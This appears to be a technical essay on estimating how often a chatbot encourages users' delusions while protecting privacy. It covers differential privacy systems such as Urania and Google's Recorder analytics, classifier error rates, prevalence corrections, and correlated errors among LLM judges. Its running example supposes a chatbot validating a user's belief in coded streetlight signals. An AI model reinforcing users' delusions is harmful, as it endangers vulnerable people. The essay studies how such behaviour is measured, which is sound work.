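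*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in a Google system that analyzes data from phones. Analysts rarely know the right cap because they cannot see the data, so the system sets it automatically. It estimates the 83rd percentile of contributions from a random part of the data, adding noise to protect privacy, and uses that estimate as the cap for the rest. The researchers chose this percentile because it requires the least data when there is one cap to set.

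With the cap at the 83rd percentile, about one in six contributors exceeds it. This is probably fine for common topics. But if people with delusions talk to a chatbot far more than average, the system would discard more of their conversations than of other people's.

Random sampling reduces the problem. If a company samples 1% of conversations, a user with 100 conversations contributes one on average and has about a 2% chance of contributing more than three. A cap of three would then remove very few conversations, and at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of 4.2.

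Counting users instead of conversations removes the need for a cap. Each user with at least one conversation showing the behavior adds 1 to the count, however much they use the chatbot. This measures how common the behavior is among users rather than among conversations, but OpenAI already publishes its mental health estimates both by user and by message.

### Negative counts and wider intervals

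Noise can push a published count below zero. It is tempting to replace negative counts with zero, but doing so raises the average. For a true count *N*, the average increase is

$$\frac{b}{2}\,e^{-N/b}$$

At ε = 0.1 with one conversation per user, *b* is 10. A count of 25 rises by 0.4 on average, but an empty category rises by 5. If the company splits the 25 cases into ten weekly counts of two or three, each count rises by about 3.9 on average, and the ten total 64 on average. In the last row of the table above, *b* is 200, and a single count of 25 would be published as 113 on average.

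The company should therefore publish negative counts as they are, and analysts should add or average the counts before rounding. If the company can publish a total directly, analysts should use it instead of adding up small slices. Each of the ten weekly counts would have its own noise, so their sum would have a standard deviation of about 45, compared with 14 for one overall count.

Analysts can easily include the noise in a confidence interval because they know its exact distribution. Sampling error and noise are independent, so their variances add:

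$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\hat N+2b^2}$$

Here $\hat N$ is the published count, which also serves as an estimate of the sampling variance. Suppose the company publishes a count of 27 at ε = 0.1. The standard error is √227, or about 15, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 57. Leaving out the noise term would give an interval of 17 to 37, which is far too narrow. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, so the exact margin is about 31 instead of 30. The formula works poorly when the published count is close to zero or negative, and calculating the likelihood of each possible true rate is better in those cases.

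To do any of this, analysts need to know ε and the maximum contribution. A company can publish both without weakening the guarantee, which holds even if an attacker knows how the system works.

### When the data determine the categories

Adding noise to each count is not enough if the categories come from the conversations. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table of phone models in which only one person owns one of the models. However noisy the count, the model's appearance in the table reveals that its owner is in the data. A cluster about coded streetlights in Norwich would expose Marta in the same way.

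One solution is to choose the categories without looking at the data and publish a noisy count for each, including empty categories. A classifier with fixed labels fits this approach well. At ε = 1, even a category with five cases would appear, and its count would have a typical error of 1.4.

The other solution is to publish a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold τ. To find τ, suppose each user contributes one conversation and Marta is the only person in a category. Without her, the category doesn't exist and has no chance of appearing. Multiplying zero by $e^{\varepsilon}$ still gives zero, so the whole probability that the category appears with her in the data has to fit within δ. Her category has a true count of 1 and appears if the noise is greater than τ − 1. For Laplace noise with *b* = 1/ε, this gives

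$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon(\tau-1)}=\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau=1+\frac{\ln\bigl(1/(2\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, τ is about 14.1.

*Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, a 2009 paper by Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, introduced this method. Three years earlier, AOL had published search logs with numbers in place of usernames, and a reporter identified a 62-year-old widow from her searches within days. Korolova and colleagues proposed keeping a limited number of searches per user, adding Laplace noise to the count of each search, and publishing only searches whose noisy counts passed a threshold. They proved that the method satisfies differential privacy and derived the formula that links the threshold to δ.

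They also suggest comparing δ with one divided by the number of users, which is 4 × 10⁻⁶ for 250,000 users. If δ were 10⁻⁶ and each user had a category to themselves, the chance that at least one of those categories appeared would be about 22%.

For the case in which each user belongs to one category, Desfontaines and colleagues worked out the rule that publishes each category with the highest probability that ε and δ allow. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two rules compare as follows with a fixed minimum of 50:

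| Users in the category | Laplace noise and threshold | Best possible rule | Fixed minimum of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% | 0% |
| 16 | 92% | 96% | 0% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |

A system with a formal guarantee can therefore publish much smaller groups than one with a fixed minimum of 50. If the 25 cases formed their own category, the system would almost certainly publish it. Allowing for sampling error, the lowest reportable rate in a sample of 250,000 would be about 1 in 11,000, compared with 1 in 4,000 under the fixed minimum.

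The fixed minimum is stricter, but it also doesn't offer comparable protection. If an outsider knows of 49 people in a category and the category appears, the outsider can infer that it includes at least one more person.

The advantage disappears at stronger privacy settings such as ε = 0.1, where the threshold rises to 132. It also disappears at ε = 1 if each user can contribute up to 10 conversations. The formula from Korolova and colleagues then gives a threshold of about 164, and a category with 25 cases has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A fixed minimum of 50 would be easier to meet in both situations.

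Better selection rules would help only a little. Harrison and Manurangsi show that when users can belong to several categories, no single rule is best for all datasets. They also find that publishing counts along with the categories makes the selection worse, because the best selection rules do not work by adding noise to a count. A study of prevalence cannot avoid this loss because the count is its result.

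### How Urania works

Urania applies these methods to open clusters. Liu and colleagues designed it so that its privacy guarantee does not depend on a language model leaving out private details. Annamalai and colleagues exploited that dependence in their copy of Clio.

Before grouping conversations, Urania needs a list of keywords to describe them. In one version, a language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, and a noisy threshold removes those that occur in too few conversations. This leaves several thousand keywords, which the model cuts to about 200. Liu and colleagues also tried building the list from word frequencies, from a public dataset, and from a mixture of public and private conversations.

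Urania then goes through these steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words, and the same model that Clio uses turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centers. It adds noise so that no single conversation has much influence on where they are. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest center but does not publish the assignments.
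3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from the list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

The last step needs no added noise, because anything a program does with results that are already private is also private. A model that did not follow its instructions still could not leak a detail from Marta's conversation, because it would never receive the conversation.

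### Where Urania loses a rare behavior

The short summary describes the whole conversation and may not mention the delusion, so Urania could scatter the 25 cases across topics, as Clio can. The published prompt also includes an instruction to ignore conversations that are not in English, which would exclude any cases in other languages.

Even if the summaries mentioned the delusion, private clustering would probably not give 25 conversations their own center. The noise that prevents one conversation from moving a center also makes small groups harder to find. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters with the weakest privacy setting that Liu and colleagues tested, and about 300 with the strongest. If it divided a sample of 250,000 conversations into 300 clusters, they would average more than 800 each.

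The noise on cluster sizes does much less damage. Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 for this step, so the typical error was about 1.4 conversations. But the noise can make an empty cluster look large enough to publish. Urania then picks random keywords for it, and the model describes a topic that no conversation was about. The random keywords keep readers from learning which clusters are empty, but an analyst looking for an unusual behavior might waste time on an invented one.

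The keyword list is another obstacle. Suppose "delusion" is among the suggested keywords for all 25 cases. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula in Urania's appendix sets a threshold of 66 conversations, and a keyword suggested for only 25 has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. Even if "delusion" passed, the model might not include it in the final 200, because the model is prompted to prefer common keywords when it has to choose.

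The paper gives an example of what happens when the right word is missing. A user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A simplified version of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

If "delusion" were on the list, it would still be ranked against 199 other keywords within each cluster. Suppose a cluster contains two of the 25 cases, giving the keyword a count of 2. With ε = 4 for the keyword counts, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 1.7, but the largest of 200 such random errors is typically about 6. A keyword that occurs in no conversation could therefore easily outrank "delusion". With ε = 1, the largest error is typically about 23, almost enough to hide all 25 cases if they were in the same cluster.

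### The comparison with a simplified Clio

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its results with those of Simple-Clio, their version of Clio, which has no formal privacy protection and uses clusters of about 150 conversations. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the reading and writing.

They measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found and how close each of Urania's summaries was to the nearest summary from Simple-Clio. They also asked a language model which system's summary better described a given conversation. The total ε in this table adds up the amounts for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list:

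| Total ε | Topic overlap | Similarity to nearest summary | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 0.748 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.774 | 64% |

Without noise, the topic overlap was 0.907, so most of the loss comes from the privacy protection rather than from describing clusters with keywords. Between the first two rows, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the topic overlap fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversations. They could not tell from their test which kinds, but rare ones are an obvious possibility.

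The similarity scores are less informative. They were highest at the strongest privacy setting, even though Urania found hardly any of the same topics there, because a few broad summaries can each be close to something in a long list. The judge's preferences are also weak evidence of quality, since both systems averaged below 1.4 when a language model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues note that people might notice the loss of detail more than the model did.

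None of these tests measured whether Urania could estimate how often a behavior occurs. Even the strongest setting gives a weak privacy guarantee. At ε = 5, a result can be 148 times as likely with a particular conversation as without it. At ε = 17, the factor is about 24 million.

Liu and colleagues also tested privacy directly. They ran Simple-Clio and Urania 200 times on about 100 invented conversations, including a sensitive medical conversation in half of the runs. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether a run had included that conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, this attack scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania.

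*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents this as evidence of "significantly stronger protection against privacy leakage". With 200 runs, however, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also used ε = 21. Annamalai and colleagues ran a much harder test with planted conversations, and Urania reduced the attacker's accuracy there.

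Urania's guarantee covers each conversation, not each user. Knop and Liu describe the limit as applying to a single user's contributions, but Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. The difference is large for people who return to the same subject. If Marta had 10 conversations in the data, a limit of ε = 5 for each would allow a combined ε of 50. All the conversations behind a published keyword could also come from one person.

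### A deployed system

Google uses differential privacy to analyze recordings in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarizes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, report that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. The system then adds noise to the topic counts. Their published example uses ε = 1, but they do not give δ.

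The phone encrypts each transcript before uploading it. The model reads it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the company running the server is not supposed to be able to read. Outsiders can check that the software matches the published code. This protects the transcripts from Google's own staff, and the noise protects users' privacy from anyone who sees the results. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent leaks through indirect signals, such as how long a program takes to run.

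Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee covers each user, but according to Cheu and colleagues, the protected unit is currently a single upload from a device. The two are the same only if each user uploads once during the analysis period. Google plans to let analysts choose other units, such as everything from one user in one week.

The design would suit counting harmful chatbot replies. Analysts can ask the model any question, because the privacy guarantee comes from the noise and the limits on contributions. Lagzdin and Ramage say the model can also rate the quality of Recorder's summaries, which is similar to rating whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion. But each upload can be used only a fixed number of times, so analysts could not keep testing revised questions on real data as Anthropic's staff do.

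*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), a set of slides for a June conference, gives more recent details of the system. The system processes up to about 100,000 inputs at a time and uses ε = 1 for "label discovery", which means finding categories in the data. One diagram shows the labels "Reminder", "Business Meeting" and "Alien encounter", and the system apparently withholds the last one because it is rare.

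A batch of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 cases of a behavior that occurs in 1 in 10,000. With the threshold of 14.1 from the earlier calculation, a label with exactly 10 cases would have a 0.8% chance of appearing. If the analysts specified the label in advance, the system could publish the count with a typical error of 1.4. Cheu and colleagues say the system supports both thresholded labels and labels specified in advance.

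Recorder analyzes only a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". A chatbot company that did the same would measure the behavior's rate only among users who had agreed to share their data. If people in crisis were less likely to agree, the estimate for all users would be too low, and ε could not be used to correct it.

### Adding noise on the user's device

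In all the systems described so far, a server counts the true answers and adds noise once. A company can instead have each user's device add noise to its answer before sending it, so the server never receives the true answer. Cheu and colleagues note that this gives less accurate results, and the difference is very large for rare behaviors.

The simplest method is randomized response. At ε = 1, each device reports the correct yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. If none of the 250,000 conversations contained the behavior, the server would still receive about 67,235 false "yes" answers on average. The 25 real cases would raise the average number of "yes" answers to about 67,247. But that number varies by about 222 by chance, so a difference of 12 would be impossible to detect.

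The server can correct for the false answers on average, but the estimate then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n}\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For 250,000 conversations at ε = 1, this is about 480, compared with 1.4 when the server adds the noise. At ε = 0.1, it is about 5,000.

The error grows with the square root of *n* because every device adds its own noise, including the 249,975 whose correct answer is "no". The number of true cases grows faster, in proportion to *n*, so a large enough sample would give a usable estimate. For a behavior that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a company would need about 2.3 billion conversations to reduce the noise to 20% of the count.

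The device itself would also have to label the conversation. Cheu and colleagues point out that phones can run only small models, which limits the quality of the labels, and that labeling can slow the phone down. This approach has little benefit for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, because the company already has the conversation.

Some systems combine the two approaches. In the "shuffler" model, each device adds noise to its report, and an intermediary mixes the reports so that the server cannot tell which device sent which. Everyone else's noise then helps hide each person, so each device can add less than it would without the mixing. According to Google's *Sharing our latest differential privacy milestones and advancements*, research on this model made a deployment on three billion devices possible. Google used the results to find out why certain smart home devices were crashing.

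## Why aggregate results cannot reveal the classifier's errors

An analyst can't tell from an aggregate count how many mistakes the classifier made. Those mistakes affect the count before the system adds differential-privacy noise or applies a minimum group size. The analyst can allow for the noise because the company can publish its exact distribution, but has no similar description of the mistakes.

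### One published number and three unknowns

A classifier flags some conversations because they contain the behavior and others by mistake. The share of all conversations that it flags is therefore

$$q = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

where *p* is the true rate of the behavior, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate.

An aggregate-only system publishes *q* and none of the other three. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use the same equation for medical tests and point out that the number of positive results cannot determine all three unknowns. Very different situations can produce the same count. In each row below, the classifier flags about 272 of 250,000 conversations:

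| True cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 0.1% | 22 or 23 | 250 |
| 300 | 90% | 0.001% | 270 | 2 or 3 |
| 2,500 | 10.8% | 0.001% | 270 | 2 or 3 |
| 0 | Any | 0.109% | 0 | 272 |

The published result is the same whether the chatbot encourages delusions in about 1 in 830 conversations (second row) or is harmless and the classifier is faulty (last row).

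The count does limit false alarms to at most 272, so if the behavior is rare, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.11%. If the analyst also assumes that recall is at least 50%, the number of true cases could still be anywhere from 0 to 544.

A total can be correct even when some labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether AI recommenders were suggesting items that exist in a catalog. The checker made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

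### A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time

The first row shows the running example with a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It finds 22 or 23 of the 25 true cases and raises 250 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%. The published rate is 10.9 in 10,000, about 11 times the true rate.

This classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

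A minimum group size of 50, or even 200, would hide the correct count of 25 but let through the count of 272, more than nine-tenths of which is errors.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that uncorrected counts overstate rare things and understate common ones. The two kinds of error balance when the true rate is

$$\frac{f}{f+(1-r)}$$

which is about 1% for this classifier. If a behavior occurred in 5% of conversations, the same classifier would report 4.6%. A company that tested it on a common behavior could easily conclude that its published rates were slightly too low.

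Comparisons between models are also less reliable. If a new model doubled the true cases from 25 to 50, the flagged count would rise from 272 to 295, which is within the normal variation between two samples. Now suppose the behavior stayed equally common, but the new model wrote in a warmer style that the classifier sometimes mistook for encouragement. If that raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the count would rise to 397.

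### Correcting the count

A company that knows the recall and the false-positive rate can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models that grade other models' work.

With the right values, the correction turns 10.9 in 10,000 back into 1 in 10,000. It does this by subtracting 10 false alarms per 10,000 conversations from 10.9 flags, so a small mistake in the first number causes a large one in the result:

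| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected rate per 10,000 | Implied cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.0 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.8 | 45 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 2.1 | 53 |
| 0.05% | 90% | 6.6 | 164 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −0.1 | −3 |

Assuming a recall of 50% instead of 90% does less damage than assuming a false-positive rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1%.

Negative values like the one in the last row occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to a film dataset where the false-positive rate was estimated from only three labeled examples. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

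A coronavirus study shows how much an estimate can depend on the false positive rate. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) came back positive. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. But they had estimated the false positive rate from 401 tests on people known not to have antibodies. Two of those tests (0.5%) were wrongly positive, but the true rate could plausibly have been 1.5%, enough to explain every positive result in the study. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this uncertainty, they estimated an infection rate between 0% and 1.8%.

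*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found that the data were consistent with zero infections, but it favored a higher range, partly because common sense ruled out zero in a county of about two million people. A company studying a new model usually has no outside knowledge that rules out zero, since the model may never encourage delusions.

### Error rates from other conversations

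A company could avoid reading private conversations by measuring the classifier's error rates on public ones, such as those in WildChat. This works only if the rates are the same for private conversations, and the trouble Anthropic had with questions tested on WildChat is a good reason to doubt that they are.

For example, if the classifier sometimes mistakes a story about a paranoid character for a real delusion, it will probably produce more false positives on WildChat, where fiction is more common. A false-positive rate of 0.2% from WildChat would give a corrected rate of −10 in 10,000 for the running example, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

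In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar problem when one model graded two others on biology questions. The grader's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests it produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A company that validated a classifier on last year's chatbot may therefore need to validate it again on this year's.

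Fiedler sensibly recommends checking that recall minus the false-positive rate is reasonably high before trusting a correction, but this check isn't enough for rare behaviors. The classifier in the running example scores 0.899 on this measure, but the correction is fragile because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

### How many checks a small error rate needs

If people confirm that *m* conversations do not contain the behavior and then run the classifier on them, the standard error of the measured false-positive rate is

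$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.005 percentage points requires an *m* of about 400,000, which is more conversations than the whole sample contains. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than six years.

The result would still be disappointing, since 0.005 percentage points is half the rate the company wants to measure. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the uncertainty about both error rates with the chance variation in the number of flags:

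$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the sample size, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labeled conversations without and with the behavior. With a sample of 250,000 conversations, 400,000 labeled negatives and 100 labeled positives, the corrected rate would be 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.9 in 10,000, so the company could not rule out a true rate of zero. Uncertainty about recall matters little here because the last term contains the square of the true rate, which makes it tiny.

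Most companies would run a much smaller check, and it might well find no errors. The rule of three gives the meaning of such a result. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* checks is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately

$$e=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so after *n* checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and recommend it for samples larger than 30.

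Suppose a company tests its classifier on 500 harmless conversations and gets no false alarms. The false-positive rate could still be 0.6%, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms in the running example. The classifier that flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would pass this test about 61% of the time. To show that false alarms don't outnumber the 25 true cases, the company would need to test the classifier on 30,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

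### What nine hours of reading would settle

One reviewer could measure false alarms with much less work by reading only the 272 flagged conversations, which include every false alarm. This would take about nine hours. The reviewer would find 22 or 23 true cases and know the precision exactly.

That would also give the false-positive rate, because the 250 false alarms came from almost 250,000 conversations, however many cases were missed. Reading a random 100 of the flagged conversations would give a rough estimate. About eight would be true cases, which implies 22 among all the flagged conversations, give or take six.

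A ban on reading conversations prevents this check, which would take nine hours. The analyst receives a count of 272 and cannot tell whether 8% or 99% of it is correct.

Even if the company allowed the check, it would not reveal the cases the classifier missed. If 22 of the flags are true cases, the sample could contain 25 true cases, with recall of about 90%, or 220, with recall of 10%. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm only positive results, although measuring both error rates normally requires confirming negative ones too.

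Reading some unflagged conversations at random is of limited help. If the classifier missed two or three cases among nearly 250,000 unflagged conversations, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, the classifier could still have missed up to about 750 cases. To rule out more than 25, the reviewer would have to read 30,000 conversations and find none.

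Low recall can hide a problem completely. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied simulated conversations with their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not help here because, with no flags and no false alarms, it returns zero for any recall above zero and is undefined (zero divided by zero) if recall is zero.

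The grading categories were part of the cause. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grading model often identified problems with orders and confirmations, but it could score only intent, personalization and brand voice. It put 113 of 114 such problems under brand voice, and the final pass-or-fail check did not use those scores. Anyone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the assistant had a problem with its tone.

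### Asking a second model

If nobody may read the conversations, another model could check them instead. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Both would flag about 20 of the 25 true cases, but the chance that both wrongly flag a particular harmless conversation would be one in a million, so almost all the conversations that both flagged would be true cases.

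Even then, the counts alone would not determine the error rates. Two classifiers produce three useful counts (conversations flagged by both, by only the first, and by only the second), but there are five unknowns: the true rate, two recalls and two false-positive rates. Three classifiers would produce seven counts for seven unknowns, which is enough in principle, but only if their errors are independent.

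There is strong evidence that different models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

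In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been.

The task was different from flagging delusions, so the figure may not carry over. If it did, both classifiers in the running example would wrongly flag the same 140 or so harmless conversations. Adding the 21 or 22 true cases would give about 160 flags, with a precision of 13%. Requiring the classifiers to agree would remove nearly half of the false alarms but make the rest look much more trustworthy.

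If a novelist asks for a scene in which a character decodes flickering streetlights, and the assistant writes the streetlights' reply, both classifiers read the same alarming words and could make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found much weaker correlations between leading models and small open ones, but the small models also made far more mistakes.

Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

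Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how many errors the models share. For private conversations, somebody again has to read some of them to create that set.

### Repeated runs, larger samples and plausible titles

Running the same classifier several times is an even weaker check. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had models label distorted patterns of thinking in five runs and treated agreement between runs as evidence that the method can produce reliable labels. But a model that misclassifies fiction will probably do so in every run. If 200 of the 250 false alarms recurred in all five runs, keeping only unanimous flags would still leave about nine false alarms for every true case.

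Repeated runs help find labels that change at random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rightly treats repeatability as a prerequisite for valid labels, since labels that change from run to run cannot all be correct. However, a classifier can also give the same wrong label on every run.

A larger sample has a similar weakness. With 2.5 million conversations, the classifier would flag about 2,725, of which 225 would be true cases, and the published rate would still be 11 times too high. The 95% interval for sampling error ignores the classifier's errors, so it would narrow around the wrong rate, from about 9.6–12.2 per 10,000 to 10.5–11.3. Lee and colleagues point out that when the sample is very large, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the labeled examples used to measure the classifier's errors.

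Finally, the analyst could cluster the flagged conversations and check whether the cluster titles make sense. If all 272 formed one cluster, about four of the 50 answers behind its title would come from true cases. The other 46 would come from false positives, and the model that wrote those answers after reading the transcripts might have made the same mistake as the classifier. If both took the novelist's scene for a real conversation about hidden messages, the title could be "Validate users' beliefs about coded signals", which would seem to confirm the classifier's result. Clio's prompts increase this risk because Anthropic wrote them to favor clear descriptions of harm.

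Cluster titles can still expose some errors. If the cluster were called "Write fiction about paranoid characters", the analyst would know something had gone wrong. But a plausible title is weak evidence that the flags are right, because the title would also be plausible if it reflected the same misreading as the flags.

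## How published studies checked their automated labels

To find out how often a classifier is wrong, someone has to compare its labels with the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such checks, mostly on samples of 50 to 200 conversations. If a behavior occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 2% chance of seeing a single case, so these checks are much better evidence of accuracy for common labels than for rare ones.

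### Reading real conversations

For the 2024 paper on Clio, Anthropic staff read 200 Claude.ai conversations, without any account information, and judged whether Claude's summary of each was accurate. Half were randomly sampled from ordinary traffic, and half had a last turn that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. Tamkin and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate, with 93% for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones. The 93% figure is the better guide to ordinary traffic, where flagged conversations are presumably far less common. Because it rests on only 100 conversations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

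The staff also scored how concerning each of the 200 conversations was, from 1 to 5, and compared their scores with Claude's. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same items, was 0.84, where 1 means identical order. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because Clio uses the scores only to compare conversations.

Mixing flagged and random conversations makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the staff and Claude both scored every flagged conversation above every random one, the correlation would be at least 0.75 even if they agreed no better than chance within each half. Agreement on the ranking also doesn't show how many conversations deserve a particular score. If Claude scored nearly everything one point higher than the staff did, the order would barely change, but the number of 5s would rise.

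A larger review covered 5,904 assignments to 183 clusters and found that 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. The titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random traffic and 96% of those from flagged traffic, where the inaccurate titles were usually too general about the type of harm. The staff checked another 1,094 assignments higher in the hierarchy and found that 97% of the titles there were accurate.

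A random sample of 5,904 conversations would contain 0.6 cases like Marta's on average. The reviewers were checking topics, so even if they had seen Marta's conversation, they would have marked it correct because it belongs in "Interpret coincidences and recurring signs". Clio could therefore get a perfect score in this review without revealing any of the 25 cases.

Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that the 2024 accuracy figures do not cover facets that require Claude to judge how the model behaved or how the user felt. The figures therefore do not cover judgments about whether an assistant encouraged a delusion.

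### Conversations with known topics

Researchers can check labels without reading the conversations if they already know the right answers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages, and tested whether Clio could recover the topics. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the list of topics. Claude then assigned each cluster to the topic that fit best, and the researchers counted how many conversations were assigned to the right topic.

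Clio's accuracy was 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. It ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, good evidence that Clio does not work much worse outside English, at least for topics. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material, which affected both the quality of the test conversations and Clio's analysis of them. Some of the topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

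The test used 20 topics of about equal size, so none of them was rare. Because the sizes are similar, each topic gains roughly as many misplaced conversations as it loses, and the totals are nearly right even though 6% of the conversations are in the wrong topic.

That balance does not hold for a rare topic. Suppose Clio classified 94% of the 250,000 conversations in the running example correctly and spread the rest evenly over the other 19 topics. A topic with 25 true cases would keep 23 or 24 of them and gain about 790 conversations that belonged elsewhere, so the published count would be more than 30 times too high.

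Synthetic conversations may also be easier to label than real ones. Claude wrote each synthetic one to fit a given subject, whereas Marta brings up the streetlights after talking about other things. Because Claude both wrote and read the conversations, the test could miss ways of talking that Claude would neither produce nor recognize.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

In their main study of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers saw only a model's labels for user messages, not the messages themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each. A program removed personal details, and the model then labeled each message, mostly with the preceding 10 messages as context.

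The researchers took further precautions when they compared ChatGPT use across occupations. An outside vendor held employment data on about 130,000 users in a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations on two parties' data without showing either party the other's records. Six of the researchers, and then the vendor, had to approve each query. The clean room released only results that covered at least 100 users.

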